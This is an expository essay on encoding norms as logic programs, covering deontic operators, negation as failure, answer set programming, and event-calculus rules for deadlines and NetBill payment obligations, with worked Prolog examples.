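# General Norms as Logic Programs: How Autonomous Agents Derive Their Own Obligations

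## Norms, agents and logic programs: the background

A norm is a rule about what an agent must do, must not do or may do. The agent can be a person, a company or a piece of software, and the norm can come from a statute, a contract or the designer of a computer system. A logic program is a set of "if" statements from which a computer derives conclusions. Marek Sergot and colleagues combined the two in the 1980s by writing the British Nationality Act 1981 as a logic program that could work out who was a citizen. The same technique was later used by researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several programs with their own goals share one environment. They wanted a program to take a general rule, such as "supply every order within 48 hours of acknowledging payment", and derive its own duties for each order.

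### Rules that an agent can break

In López y López, Luck and d'Inverno's *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, an autonomous agent has goals, actions it can perform, beliefs about its surroundings, and motivations, which are preferences that determine how much each goal matters to it. It weighs a norm against everything else it wants. It may adopt a norm and intend to comply, or adopt it and then reject it when it is time to act, so a designer who lets such agents into a system cannot count on compliance.

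In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) define a normative multi-agent system as one whose agents "can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms" and whose normative system specifies how and how far the agents may change those norms. They rejected an earlier definition by Jones and Carmo, partly because it gave the agents no control over the norms.

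The alternative to a norm is a constraint that makes violation impossible. For example, an order form can refuse to accept a negative quantity. Boella and colleagues quote Meyer and Wieringa, who complained in 1993 that specifications of computer systems usually just ruled out illegal behaviour. Such specifications have no place for instructions about what should happen when somebody does the illegal thing anyway. In *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum call requirements that are ideal but violable "soft" constraints.

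Soft constraints require someone to monitor what the agents do, and Boella and colleagues expect the system to punish breaches or reward good behaviour. Hard constraints would make this unnecessary, but they are unavailable for much of what people want from agents, because code cannot guarantee, for example, that a van reaches a customer by Thursday.

### Obligation, prohibition and permission

An obligation binds an agent to an act or a state of affairs, and the agent violates it by failing to fulfil it. A prohibition binds the agent to avoid something. These are roughly the definitions in Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn's *Modeling Obligations with Event-Calculus*. The event calculus is a method for deriving what holds at a given time from the events that started and ended it. Nobody can violate a permission. For example, a shop that may offer gift wrapping but doesn't has done nothing wrong.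 Hashmi and colleagues therefore give permissions no direct role in checking compliance, and use them only to establish that there is no obligation or prohibition to the contrary.

Deontic logic, the logic of these notions, needs only obligation as its starting point. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, write $OB\,p$ for "it is obligatory that $p$" and define the other two from it:

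$$IM\,p \equiv OB\,\neg p \qquad\qquad PE\,p \equiv \neg OB\,\neg p$$

$p$ is impermissible when its negation is obligatory, and permissible when its negation is not obligatory. In the logic of necessity, whatever is necessary is also true. Deontic logic deliberately omits the corresponding inference from $OB\,p$ ("$p$ is obligatory") to $p$, because people don't always meet their obligations. Gupta and colleagues give the example of unpaid parking fines.

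In 1990, Sergot distinguished *qualification norms* from *norms of conduct*, as Akinkunmi and Babalola (2018) report in *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming*. A qualification norm defines a legal property or relationship, such as who is a citizen or what counts as a confidential document, and obliges nobody to do anything. A norm of conduct describes how an ideal agent would behave in given circumstances, and a real agent violates it by behaving otherwise. *A Principled Approach to Developing LKSs*, a work on legal knowledge systems, draws a slightly different distinction, between norms of conduct and norms of competence, which regulate how people create, change and apply other norms.

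The distinction between Sergot's two kinds of norm depends partly on how a rule is phrased. "Any person born in the UK becomes a British citizen" looks like a pure qualification norm, but Akinkunmi and Babalola encode it as an obligation on the government to grant citizenship to each such person, which the government could fail to do. This suits a formalism built around obligations, but it changes the rule's content, because a newborn who would have been a citizen automatically now depends on officials to grant citizenship.

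### What a norm of conduct consists of

The example for the rest of the discussion is a norm of conduct that Akinkunmi and Babalola use themselves, in which an agent must supply an order within 48 hours of receiving the acknowledgement of payment. A slightly simpler version has the shop acknowledge the payment itself:

> A shop must supply an order within 48 hours of acknowledging payment for it.

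Akinkunmi and Babalola follow a 1999 paper by Marín and Sartor in giving every norm of conduct four properties. The *effect* is what the agent must do or refrain from doing, in this case supply the order. The *condition* is the situation that calls for the effect, in this case an acknowledged payment. *Applicability* is the time at which the condition must hold for the effect to hold. *Validity* is whether the norm belongs to the body of rules in force at the time in question. If the shop adopted its 48-hour rule in March, the rule was not valid in February, so a late delivery that month could not breach it.

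Condition and applicability are closely related, and when Akinkunmi and Babalola return to Marín and Sartor later in the paper, they list only three issues, treating the condition as part of applicability. They also take from Marín and Sartor a more useful distinction between a norm's *external time*, the period during which it is valid, and its *internal time*, the period in which the agent has to act. The shop's rule may be valid for years, but its internal time is 48 hours and starts afresh with every acknowledgement, so the rule has as many internal times as the shop has paid orders. Akinkunmi and Babalola call a rule of this general form a high-level norm, as opposed to a low-level instruction that already specifies the act and the hour.

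López y López and colleagues divide a norm into more parts. Their "context" corresponds to the condition and their "normative goals" to the effect, but they also record who must comply, who benefits, which exceptional states excuse an agent from punishment, and what rewards or punishments follow. They separate the abstract norm, which exists in the society at large, from the *norm instances* that agents work with, one for each agent the norm addresses. This division is too coarse for the shop, which has only one instance of the 48-hour rule but must keep three duties apart when it has three paid orders.

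### Facts and rules

Suppose the shop has taken three orders, with time measured in hours from some arbitrary zero. It acknowledges payment for order 1 at hour 10 and supplies it at hour 40. It acknowledges order 2 at hour 20 and never supplies it. It acknowledges order 3 at hour 50 and has not supplied it yet. The clock stands at hour 80. As a logic program:

```
acknowledged(order1, 10).
acknowledged(order2, 20).
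acknowledged(order3, 50).
supplied(order1, 40).
now(80).
```

Each line is a *fact*, a statement the program takes as true without further support. The word before the bracket names a property or relation, and the items inside are the things it applies to. Orders 2 and 3 have no line about supply. In the story, one is never supplied and the other has not been supplied yet, but at hour 80 their records differ only in the hour of acknowledgement.

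A *rule* lets the program derive statements that nobody entered:

```
delivered(O) :- supplied(O, T).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". The *head*, to its left, is the statement the rule can establish, and the *body*, to its right, gives the conditions for it. Words that begin with a capital letter are *variables*, which can stand for anything, so the rule covers every order. O counts as delivered if the shop supplied O at some time T. The program derives `delivered(order1)` from the fourth fact. A fact is a rule with an empty body.

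Logic programs apply rules only from body to head. In classical logic, "B if A" also lets us infer "not A" from "not B". Brass (2017), in *Logic Programming and Deductive Databases*, warns that logic programming does not use this reversed form, so it matters which statement the programmer puts in the head. This restriction suits norms quite well. If a rule derives a duty to supply from an acknowledged payment, the program should not infer from a failure to supply that the customer never paid.

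### Negation as failure

Shops also care about what has not happened. A second rule picks out the paid orders that are still open:

```
outstanding(O) :- acknowledged(O, T), not delivered(O).
```

The comma means "and". The word `not` stands for *negation as failure*: `not delivered(order2)` is true because the program tries to derive `delivered(order2)` and cannot. The program concludes that orders 2 and 3 are outstanding. (It has concluded nothing about lateness, since no rule so far mentions a time limit.)

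The rule uses `delivered` because a variable keeps one value throughout a rule. The shorter version `outstanding(O) :- acknowledged(O, T), not supplied(O, T)` would only check for a supply at the hour of acknowledgement. The shop acknowledged order 1 at hour 10 and supplied it at hour 40, so the program would find no `supplied(order1, 10)` and treat the order as outstanding even after delivery.

Negation as failure rests on the *closed-world assumption* that whatever the program cannot derive is false. People make the same assumption when they read a timetable and conclude that there is no train at 9:15 because none is listed. The assumption is safe only if the list is complete. Brass gives the example of a library program with a rule that a book is borrowed if the catalogue contains it and the program cannot show that it is available. If the program can derive no facts about availability,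 Prolog derives that a catalogued book is on loan only because data is missing.

Such conclusions are also provisional. If a clerk finds a mislaid delivery note and adds `supplied(order2, 60)`, the program no longer derives `outstanding(order2)`. Logicians call this kind of reasoning *nonmonotonic*, unlike classical logic, where a new premise never removes an old conclusion.

### Prolog and answer set programming

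Two families of systems run programs like these. Prolog, the older one, answers queries and does only the work each query requires. Given the query `outstanding(order2)`, it looks for a rule with a matching head, sets O to `order2`, and checks the conditions in the body from left to right. It finds the acknowledgement at hour 20, then tries to derive `delivered(order2)` by looking for a supply of order 2. It finds none, so the derivation fails, the `not` succeeds, and the answer is yes. With a variable in the query, `outstanding(O)`, Prolog returns order 2 and, on request, order 3.

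Answer set programming, or ASP, normally starts from the whole program. A solver computes *answer sets*, each a complete and consistent collection of statements that the rules support. The shop's program has exactly one. Other programs have several, and Gupta and colleagues show how two rules are enough to produce two. Adapted to order 3, their pattern looks like this:

```
supply(order3)   :- not withhold(order3).
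withhold(order3) :- not supply(order3).
```

To test whether a set of statements is an answer set, one deletes every rule whose body contains `not` in front of a statement in the set, then removes the remaining `not` conditions, which the set satisfies. The set passes if the remaining rules derive exactly its members. For the set containing only `supply(order3)`, the second rule is deleted and the first loses its condition and becomes a fact. This derives only `supply(order3)`, so the set passes. The set containing only `withhold(order3)` passes in the same way. The empty set fails because both rules remain and derive both statements. The set containing both statements fails because no rule remains, so nothing is derived. The solver therefore returns two possible worlds, one in which the shop supplies order 3 and one in which it doesn't. An ordinary Prolog system given the query `supply(order3)`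 would loop from `supply` to `withhold` and back.

ASP programmers rule out possibilities with *integrity constraints*, which are rules with a body and no head. A constraint eliminates every answer set in which its body is true. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a constraint that no dead person breathes. The line `:- withhold(order3).` would leave the shop one possible world, in which it supplies the order. Like the hard constraint of the order form, it would remove the breach from the solutions.

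The two families are less distinct than they used to be. Gupta and colleagues work with s(CASP), a system that interprets programs by the rules of ASP but starts from a query, as Prolog does.

### A second kind of negation

Negation as failure does not distinguish between knowing that a parcel did not arrive and having no news of it, though a shop may need to. In *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991) considered it an important limitation of traditional logic programming that it could not deal directly with incomplete information. They added a second negation alongside negation as failure. Later authors often call it *strong negation*, and ASP programs mark it with a minus sign.

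The statement `-delivered(order2)` is true only if some fact or rule establishes it. According to lecture slides from TU Dresden, `-a` holds when `-a` is in the answer set, and `not a` holds when `a` is absent from it. An answer set cannot contain both a statement and its strong negation, but it may contain neither. Suppose the carrier confirms that order 2 never reached the customer, and the shop enters `-delivered(order2)`. Then `not delivered` is true of orders 2 and 3, while `-delivered` is true only of order 2. A rule that refunds customers based on `not delivered` would also issue a refund for every parcel whose delivery note somebody forgot to enter. A rule that requires `-delivered` avoids this, but it leaves a customer without a refund until someone confirms the loss.

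The choice between the two negations also affects permission. Gupta and colleagues translate a negation in front of a deontic operator as negation as failure, so an act is permissible when the program cannot derive that it is forbidden. Akinkunmi and Babalola also write permission as a negated prohibition, but they derive it from explicit rules, such as one that permits members of a university to wear their official identity cards on duty. The two treatments may always agree in practice as long as the rulebook is complete. If a programmer forgets to encode a prohibition, the program permits the forbidden act under the first treatment and derives nothing about it under the second.

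## General rules versus ready-made instructions, and what the difference means for autonomy

A shop owner can enter "supply order 2 by hour 68" into the shop's software, or enter the 48-hour rule once and have the software work out each order's deadline. Akinkunmi and Babalola call the dated instruction a low-level norm and the 48-hour rule a high-level norm. A low-level norm states what an agent must or must not do, and when or by when. Its only condition is that the stated time arrives, which they liken to an alarm clock going off. A high-level norm describes a condition, an effect and the relation in time between them. They argue that high-level norms are closer to real rules of conduct, which often depend on events. One of their examples is a robotic sweeper that must start work within five minutes after snow stops.

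In Prolog, one line turns the shop's general rule into dated instructions:

```
supply_by(O, D) :- acknowledged(O, T), D is T + 48.
```

The shop must supply each order within 48 hours of acknowledging payment for it. The program derives `supply_by(order1, 58)`, `supply_by(order2, 68)` and `supply_by(order3, 98)` from the acknowledgements at hours 10, 20 and 50. Each has the form of a low-level norm, although nobody entered it.

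### Parking by the clock and by the weather

Akinkunmi and Babalola illustrate the distinction with two parking rules. One forbids parking between 10am and 5pm, and the other forbids it from when rain starts until 15 minutes after it stops. They count the first rule as low-level because it applies only within a specific time frame. The second applies whenever it rains, so the agent has to decide whether it applies now.

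Suppose it rains from 2:10 to 3:00. The weather rule then forbids parking from 2:10 to 3:15. If a second shower lasts from 3:10 to 3:30, the ban continues until 3:45. Anyone could write these times down afterwards, but a driver needs them before parking, and no list drawn up in advance can supply them. A list with any forbidden minutes is wrong if the day stays dry, and an empty list is wrong if it rains. A good forecast makes errors rarer, but the list still follows the forecast instead of the actual rain, which is what the rule depends on.

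A traffic warden could send drivers messages as the weather changed, but could not send a complete low-level instruction at 2:10, because nobody would know yet when the ban would end. The warden would have to send one message when the rain started and another when it stopped, giving the time the ban ends. The drivers would get accurate instructions, but only because the warden was applying the weather rule for them.

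The clock rule is a less convincing example of a low-level norm. It covers every driver and every day, so a driver still has to infer that it forbids parking this car at noon today. Akinkunmi and Babalola treat two distinctions as one: whether the clock or an event triggers the rule, and whether someone has already specified the agent, the act and the time. Their own tax example shows that these distinctions are separate. They present the rule that taxpayers must pay within the first 31 days of the year as a low-level norm, but they encode it as a general rule that treats the calendar year as the situation and covers any taxpayer in any year. The important difference between the clock and weather rules is that a clerk with a calendar could expand only the clock rule into a complete list of instructions for next year.

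### The argument from autonomy

Akinkunmi and Babalola think agents should work with general rules partly because this makes them more autonomous. Their argument can be set out in steps:

1. An agent that needs an outside source to tell it what it must do, and when, is less autonomous than one that can work this out for itself.
2. An agent that has only low-level norms needs such a source for every new duty.
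3. An agent that has high-level norms can derive its duties and their times from the rules and from what it knows of the situation.
4. So an agent with high-level norms is more autonomous than an agent with only low-level ones.

They also make the stronger claim that "truly autonomous agents must be able to work with high level norms". The steps above don't support this, because they show at most that general rules add to an agent's autonomy. An agent could lack this kind of independence and still have others.

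The agent also still depends on someone outside for the rules themselves. The shop's program got the 48-hour limit from the owner, but the owner only had to state it once, instead of sending an instruction for every order. This makes the agent less dependent on the owner, and the practical difference is large for a shop with a thousand orders a week.

Akinkunmi and Babalola compare ready-made instructions to low-level programming and general rules to high-level programming. A low-level programmer spells out the operations a processor will carry out, while a high-level programmer writes more general statements that a compiler translates into those operations. The comparison works because a general rule also has to be turned into specific instructions before an agent can act on it. It works less well for timing, since a compiler normally finishes before the program runs, but the deadline for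 order 2 depends on an hour that nobody knew when the owner wrote the rule.

The comparison with high-level languages is weak support for the claim about autonomy. These languages save programmers effort, but they don't make the computer any more independent of its programmer. A compiler can also run on a different machine from the one that executes the result, and similarly, one system can derive instructions from general norms for another to follow.

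### Where the rule runs

In *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Artikis and Sergot wrote general rules for NetBill, a protocol for buying and selling digital goods online. Under one rule, a consumer who validly accepts a merchant's quote must pay the agreed price. Akinkunmi and Babalola classify this work as high-level, but Artikis and Sergot say they take a "bird's eye view" of the system and leave aside how an agent reasons about what it should do. They study *open* systems, in which parties with competing interests build the agents and nobody can inspect an agent's internal state, so their rules refer only to what an outsider can observe.

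They describe several ways of running the same rules. A central server can work out every participant's permissions and obligations and send out the results. Alternatively, each participant can run its own copy of the program, or some can run a copy while others ask a trusted third party. The logic program is the same in each case, but with a central server, a consumer's software simply receives a notice that it must pay. It then relies on an external system for each of its duties, which is what Akinkunmi and Babalola complain about. Writing norms as general rules therefore allows an agent to derive its own duties but doesn't ensure that it will. The agent also needs access to the rules, the relevant facts and a program that can apply the rules to those facts.

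The facts needed to apply a rule are often scattered among the participants. In one version of the NetBill rules, a consumer may accept a quote only if it can afford the price. The consumer knows its own bank balance, but the other participants may not, so the agent is better placed than the server to apply this rule. Artikis and Sergot suggest treating the balance as a certificate that the consumer gives to whatever computes the permissions. The server has the advantage with other rules. For example, the authority that admits new consumers is permitted to do so only while there are at most twice as many consumers as merchants, and an applicant may not know how many of each there are.

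Some norms depend on conditions that exist only inside the agent, such as its intentions. Sadri, Stathis and Toni, in *Normative KGP Agents*, give the example of a norm that requires homeowners who plan an extension to notify the local authority before building it. A central server that cannot see into the agent cannot detect the plan until the agent announces it, which is what the norm requires, so the norm works only if the agent applies it to itself. This is a better reason for putting general rules inside agents than the general appeal to autonomy, though it covers only norms with conditions of this kind.

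An agent that knows the rules can also look ahead. Artikis and Sergot point out that agents can use the rules to decide whether to enter a system at all and to plan how to avoid later conflicts. A consumer that knows the payment rule can work out what it will owe before it accepts a quote, whereas one that receives only ready-made instructions finds out afterwards. A server could answer hypothetical questions such as "what would I owe if I accepted?", but the consumer would then have to reveal what it was considering.

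### Deriving a duty and choosing whether to obey it

Akinkunmi and Babalola never define autonomy, and the word has several meanings in research on agents. Lopez y Lopez's *Social Power and Norms* (2003) uses it to include deciding whether to comply with a norm. She thinks an agent may reasonably accept a punishment if the alternative is to give up an important goal.

One delivery program might derive every deadline from the 48-hour rule and always meet it if it can, because its designer gave it no way to do otherwise. Another might receive its deadlines from head office but weigh each one against the cost of the trip and the likely penalty before deciding whether to comply. The first program is more autonomous on Akinkunmi and Babalola's argument, while the second is more autonomous by Lopez y Lopez's standard. These judgments are compatible because the first program is independent in working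 out its obligations and the second in deciding whether to meet them.

Dybalova (2017), in *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives*, reports that Castelfranchi and Falcone treat autonomy as a relation in which an agent is autonomous from someone with respect to some function, action or goal. By this definition, general rules can make an agent autonomous from the rule-giver with respect to finding out its duties, but they don't make it autonomous with respect to obeying them. Dybalova describes an agent that can violate a norm as "norm autonomous", and an agent could have this autonomy whether it derived the norm or received it by message.

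Dybalova defines autonomy as the freedom to select a course of action, and by that definition a general rule gives the agent no more autonomy than a ready-made instruction. The shop's program has the same choices whether it derives `supply_by(order2, 68)` or reads it in a message. It may supply the order at any time up to hour 68 and will be late afterwards. Dybalova also reports Barber and Martin's view that an agent with no part in decision-making is "command driven" and has no autonomy. Arguably, a program that derives its commands from a fixed rulebook and always carries them out is still command driven.

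Still, being able to derive its duties can help an agent that does make choices. A driver who knows the weather rule can dispute an instruction not to park by pointing out that it hasn't rained all day, while one who receives only the instruction has to trust the sender or risk ignoring it.

### Two levels or two layers?

Akinkunmi and Babalola sort earlier work by how it represents norms. They classify work by Stratulat and colleagues, Sadri and colleagues, and King and colleagues (2017) as low-level, and work by Artikis and Sergot and by Governatori, Rotolo and Sartor (2005) as high-level. These labels accurately describe certain formulas in the papers but are less reliable for whole systems. The clearest case is the system of Sadri and colleagues.

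General rules inside the agent produce its statements about duties. These statements look low-level because an obligation names an act, an agent and a time, and a prohibition names an act, an agent and a range of times. Each rule has the form "if an agent has this role and these conditions hold, then it has this obligation or prohibition". The agent assumes the obligation in order to satisfy the rule, a method called abduction. Under one rule, a traffic warden who is on duty in an area and observes a car parked there must issue a fine one time step later. Another rule requires a car's owner who observes a fine to pay it five time steps later.

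These rules have everything that Akinkunmi and Babalola require of a high-level norm: a condition, an effect and a relation in time between the two. A parked car triggers the warden's duty and a fine triggers the owner's, although Akinkunmi and Babalola say that the condition for most of the norms in this work is "set by time itself". Even the parking ban that looks most like their low-level example has further conditions. In Sadri and colleagues' example, parking is forbidden between 10:00 and 17:00, and the agent derives the ban from a rule that applies to drivers in the city centre on working days.

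Sadri and colleagues also contrast their "agent's view" with the bird's eye view in earlier work by Artikis, Pitt and Sergot. This contrast complicates the argument from autonomy, because the agent works out its own obligations from general rules in the system classified as low-level. The designers of the system classified as high-level specify the rules from outside, and a central server may do all the work.

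There is less evidence about the other papers. According to Akinkunmi and Babalola, King and colleagues write an obligation as `obl(a, d)`, meaning that someone must do act *a* before deadline *d*. They call this a *fluent*, a property that can start and stop holding. Something has to start a fluent, and in systems of this type it is usually a general rule about events. Artikis and Sergot's program also contains obligation fluents, one of which starts when a consumer accepts a quote. So "low-level" probably describes only the output of King's system, though the formula alone isn't enough to confirm this.

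Akinkunmi and Babalola describe Stratulat's obligations as triples of an agent, a type of action and a time interval. In *Temporal reasoning*, Stratulat, Clerin-Debart and Enjalbert (2001) describe a model of this general kind, in which they reduce constraints about obligation to constraints about time. The low-level label fits because after such a reduction we only have to check whether the right act happened at the right time, though the reduction doesn't explain where the obligations came from.

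The high-level label also needs some qualification. Artikis and Sergot's payment rule states a condition and an effect, but the deadline comes from a separate "timeout" event, so the rule itself doesn't relate the two times as Akinkunmi and Babalola's definition requires. Governatori, Rotolo and Sartor fit the definition better. Akinkunmi and Babalola give the general form of their rules as

$$\text{condition} : t \Rightarrow \text{effect} : t \pm k$$

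where the effect holds some number of time units $k$ before or after the condition. They translate the shop's rule into this form, with an acknowledgement at time $t$ and an obligation to supply at $t + 48$. They then describe the obligation that results for a particular order as "a low-level norm".

On Akinkunmi and Babalola's account, a high-level norm produces low-level ones, so it is more accurate to think of the two levels as layers of a single system, with general rules on top and dated duties for particular agents underneath. They come close to saying this in their conclusion, where they admit that low-level norms make contradictions easier to detect and that an agent needs a mechanism for converting high-level norms into low-level ones when required. Suppose the shop also has a rule against delivering on public holidays. Nobody can tell from the two general rules alone whether they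 clash over order 2. Once the times are filled in, the shop has from hour 20 to hour 68 to supply the order, and the rules clash if a holiday covers that whole period.

The argument from autonomy, then, contrasts an agent that has both general rules and dated duties with one that has only the dated duties. A formula such as `obl(a, d)` is not enough to tell which kind of agent is using it.

### What general rules cost the agent

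An agent that receives the message "no parking until 3:15" needs only a clock, but one that applies the weather rule needs to know when the rain started and stopped. It may park illegally if its sensor misses a shower, or drive past a legal space if the sensor mistakes a street-cleaning lorry for rain. A program that uses negation as failure is especially vulnerable to missed showers, because it treats the absence of any record of rain as proof that the weather is dry. Lopez y Lopez notes that autonomous agents have limited knowledge and perception, and under general rules those limits affect whether an agent knows what its duties are.

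In the rules of Sadri and colleagues, an agent's obligations depend explicitly on what it observes, because the conditions use the word `observed`. If the traffic warden overlooks a parked car, the program derives no duty to issue a fine, and the warden has no record of having missed anything. Late observations can also cause problems. In one example, an agent observes at time 12 that another agent issued a fine at time 10. The rule for paying fines sets the deadline five steps after the observation, at time 17. An authority that counted from the moment of issue would expect payment at time 15, so the agent could follow its own rule and still pay late by the authority's count.

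A central server gives every agent the same answer, though sometimes a wrong one. When each agent instead derives its own duties, two drivers on the same street can disagree about whether it is still raining, and so about whether they may park. Artikis and Sergot propose trusted third parties for agents without their own copy of the program, and these could also settle such disagreements.

The agent must also reason while it is running, often with other work to do. Artikis and Sergot note that designers usually have more resources at design time than agents have at run time, so designers may be better placed to solve some problems in advance. Sadri and colleagues found a related inefficiency in the simple version of their own model, where the agent replaces all its norm-driven goals each time it successfully works out its duties. They call this "obviously wasteful" because the agent loses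 any planning it has already done for duties that haven't changed.

The shop's program could save some of this work by deriving each deadline once, when it acknowledges the payment, and storing the result. It would then have to keep the stored duties up to date. If the customer cancels order 2 at hour 30, the program must delete `supply_by(order2, 68)`, or it will go on treating the order as owed.

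## Obligations that events switch on and off

A program that uses the event calculus keeps a record of what happened and when, and has rules for which events start and end each fluent. From these it works out what holds at any moment, so it doesn't have to delete stored duties, such as the duty to supply a cancelled order. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced the method in 1986, and Artikis and Sergot used it to write their NetBill rules.

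### How a fluent persists

`happens(E, T)` means that event E occurs at time T. `initiates(E, F = V, T)` means that E, if it occurs at T, starts a period in which fluent F has the value V, and `terminates(E, F = V, T)` means that E ends such a period. `holdsAt(F = V, T)`, which the program derives, means that F has the value V at T. For the shop, a programmer could write:

```
initiates(acknowledge(O), owed(O) = true, T).
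initiates(supply(O), owed(O) = false, T).
initiates(cancel(O), owed(O) = false, T).
```

The other rules are the same for every application. With the variables renamed, Artikis and Sergot's version is:

```
holdsAt(F = V, T) :-
    happens(E, S), S < T,
    initiates(E, F = V, S),
    not broken(F = V, S, T).

broken(F = V, S, T) :-
    happens(E, R), S =< R, R < T,
    terminates(E, F = V, R).

terminates(E, F = V, T) :-
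    initiates(E, F = W, T), V \= W.
```

Under the first rule, a fluent has a value if an earlier event gave it that value and nothing has ended it since. The second rule defines when a value has ended. The third ends the old value when an event starts a new one, so a fluent cannot have two values at once. A further rule covers values that hold from time 0, which the programmer declares with `initially`.

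The shop acknowledged payment for order 2 at hour 20, and the customer cancelled the order at hour 30. When queried about hour 25, the program finds the acknowledgement and no event between then and hour 25 that ended the obligation, so it derives that the shop owes the order. When queried about hour 31, it finds the cancellation and derives nothing. The programmer doesn't have to state that the order is still owed at hours 21, 22 and 23, because negation as failure makes `not broken` true unless the program can derive that an event ended the obligation. The program can still answer queries about hour 25 after the cancellation, which would help in a dispute. But if nobody records the cancellation, the program will treat the order as owed indefinitely.

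Because both inequalities are strict, the starting and ending events must each come before T. The shop therefore does not yet owe order 2 at hour 20 itself, and it still owes the order at hour 30, the moment of cancellation. *Formal Specification of Artificial Institutions Using the Event Calculus* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2008) uses the same convention in a variant where time consists of whole numbers, so an event at time *t* changes a fluent from *t* + 1.

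### The rules for a NetBill purchase

In NetBill, a merchant quotes a price to a consumer, who may accept it. The merchant then sends the goods to an intermediary server and the consumer sends the server a payment order. The server transfers the money and releases the goods. Artikis and Sergot start, end and enforce the consumer's obligation to pay with four rules, given here with shorter names and without the conditions about who plays which role:

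```
initiates(accept(C, M, G, P), obl(C, pay(G, P)) = true, T) :-
    holdsAt(pow(C, accept(C, M, G, P)) = true, T).

initiates(pay(C, G, P), obl(C, pay(G, Q)) = false, T) :-
    holdsAt(obl(C, pay(G, Q)) = true, T), P >= Q.

initiates(timeout(G), obl(C, pay(G, P)) = false, T) :-
    holdsAt(obl(C, pay(G, P)) = true, T).

initiates(timeout(G), suspendedUntil(C) = T + 10, T) :-
    holdsAt(obl(C, pay(G, P)) = true, T),
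    holdsAt(violation(C) = false, T).
```

When a consumer accepts a merchant's quote for goods, the consumer becomes obliged to pay the quoted price, provided the consumer had the power to accept. Paying at least that price ends the obligation. A timeout event occurs a fixed time after the acceptance. If the obligation still stands then, the timeout ends it and suspends the consumer for ten time units, during which the consumer cannot accept quotes.

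The last condition concerns an earlier violation, which the program records when a consumer accepts a quote it cannot afford. If the consumer then pays on time, the violation has no consequences. If not, the timeout removes the consumer role instead of suspending the consumer.

The condition `violation(C) = false` is stricter than `not holdsAt(violation(C) = true, T)` because it requires a recorded value of false, and Artikis and Sergot don't require every fluent to always have a value. The programmer must therefore declare `initially(violation(C) = false)` for a consumer with a clean history. Without that line, a consumer whose debt is unpaid at the timeout would receive neither penalty.

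### Institutional power

The fluent `pow` in the first rule stands for *institutional power*, the capacity to change somebody's status or obligations under an institution's rules by performing a particular act. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, give the example of banging a mallet on the table to close a meeting, which works only if the person with the mallet has the power to close it. They call an act *valid* if the agent had the power to perform it at the time.

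Having the power to do something is different from having permission or being physically able to do it. Artikis and Sergot borrow an example from David Makinson about a priest whose church forbids him to marry a couple of mixed religion unless they promise to raise their children in the faith. If he performs the ceremony without the promise, the couple are still married, though the church may punish him. He had the power to marry them but not the permission. A priest who is too ill to hold the ceremony also keeps his power to marry people.

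In NetBill, a consumer has the power to accept a quote if the merchant issued it validly and it has not expired. The consumer is permitted to accept only if it also has enough available funds. In Artikis and Sergot's sample run, an agent named ag3 accepts a quote of 23 for a book that it can't afford. The acceptance is forbidden but valid, so ag3 owes 23. It then tries to resign as a consumer but fails because the debt is outstanding. It sends a payment of 13, which is too small to end the obligation, and loses its consumer role at the timeout.

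If a forbidden acceptance had no effect, the merchant would have no contract, and a consumer could escape a bad purchase by proving that it had lacked the money to pay. Separating the power to accept from permission to accept lets the merchant keep the contract while the system penalises the consumer.

An agent can also have permission without power. Suppose merchants can issue valid quotes only to consumers who ask for them, but may send each consumer up to ten unsolicited quotes. These are then just advertising. The merchant faces no penalty for sending them, but a consumer cannot create a contract by accepting one.

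Removing power is a useful penalty when fines don't work. Artikis and Sergot fine a merchant who sends a forbidden quote, and add interest if the fine exceeds the merchant's current balance. Because a merchant without enough available funds escapes the fine, they also suspend any merchant who has sent 100 unsolicited quotes to one consumer. Their rules leave a smaller gap that they don't mention. If the fine is 100 and interest is 10 per cent, a merchant with a balance of 50 and available funds of 105 pays nothing, because the balance is too low for the plain fine and the available funds are too low for the 110 due with interest.

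The penalty for ag3 has an odd side effect. Artikis and Sergot say that an agent that loses a role also loses the obligations attached to it. Expulsion would therefore release a consumer from the debt on a second unpaid contract, even though the consumer can't escape that debt by resigning.

### One purchase with three endings

Suppose a merchant quotes 23 for a book at time 0, a consumer accepts at 5, and the timeout comes at 15. The consumer can afford the book and has no recorded violation. Quotes last ten time units, so the acceptance is valid. The obligation to pay 23 therefore holds from just after time 5.

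In the first version, the consumer pays 23 at time 9. The obligation holds at that point, so the payment changes its value from true to false. When the timeout occurs at time 15, the program looks for an event that ended the obligation at or after time 5 and before time 15. It finds the payment, so `holdsAt(obl(C, pay(book, 23)) = true, 15)` fails and the timeout has no effect.

In the second version, the consumer pays at exactly 15. The program again looks for an ending event before 15. Neither the payment nor the timeout counts, because both occur at 15 and `broken` requires R < T. The obligation therefore still holds at 15, so both conditions of the suspension rule are true and the consumer is suspended from the market until time 25. The payment also takes effect, so the consumer is penalized for not paying despite having paid in full. Entering the two events in a different order makes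 no difference, because the rules compare only their times.

In the third version, the consumer never pays. The obligation holds at 15 for the same reason, and the timeout suspends the consumer until 25, the same penalty as for paying at the last moment. The timeout also ends the obligation, so the program no longer lists the debt, though the merchant has received nothing. Artikis and Sergot note that a merchant might still want to complete the sale, but they omit the rules for this from their paper.

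Most people would take "pay by 15" to include a payment at 15. If time consists of whole numbers, a designer can allow this by scheduling the timeout for 16. With real-number time, which Artikis and Sergot also allow, no moment comes right after 15, so the suspension rule would need an extra condition that no sufficient payment happens at the timeout.

A similar problem occurs when the obligation starts. Suppose the consumer accepts and pays at the same instant, time 5. The obligation does not yet hold at 5, so the payment cannot end it. The obligation then starts, and the timeout at 15 suspends the consumer despite the immediate payment. A system that lets people accept and pay with one click would have to record the payment slightly after the acceptance.

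### Two debts and one payment

The payment rule matches a payment to a debt by comparing the consumer, the goods and the price. Suppose a consumer agrees to buy a copy of the same book from each of two merchants, at 23 and at 20. The program derives two obligations. If the consumer then sends a single payment of 23, the rule ends both obligations, which total 43, because 23 is at least as large as either price.

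If both merchants charge 23, the program derives only one obligation. The obligation's terms include the consumer, the goods and the price but not the merchant, so both contracts produce the same fluent, and the second acceptance starts a fluent that already holds.

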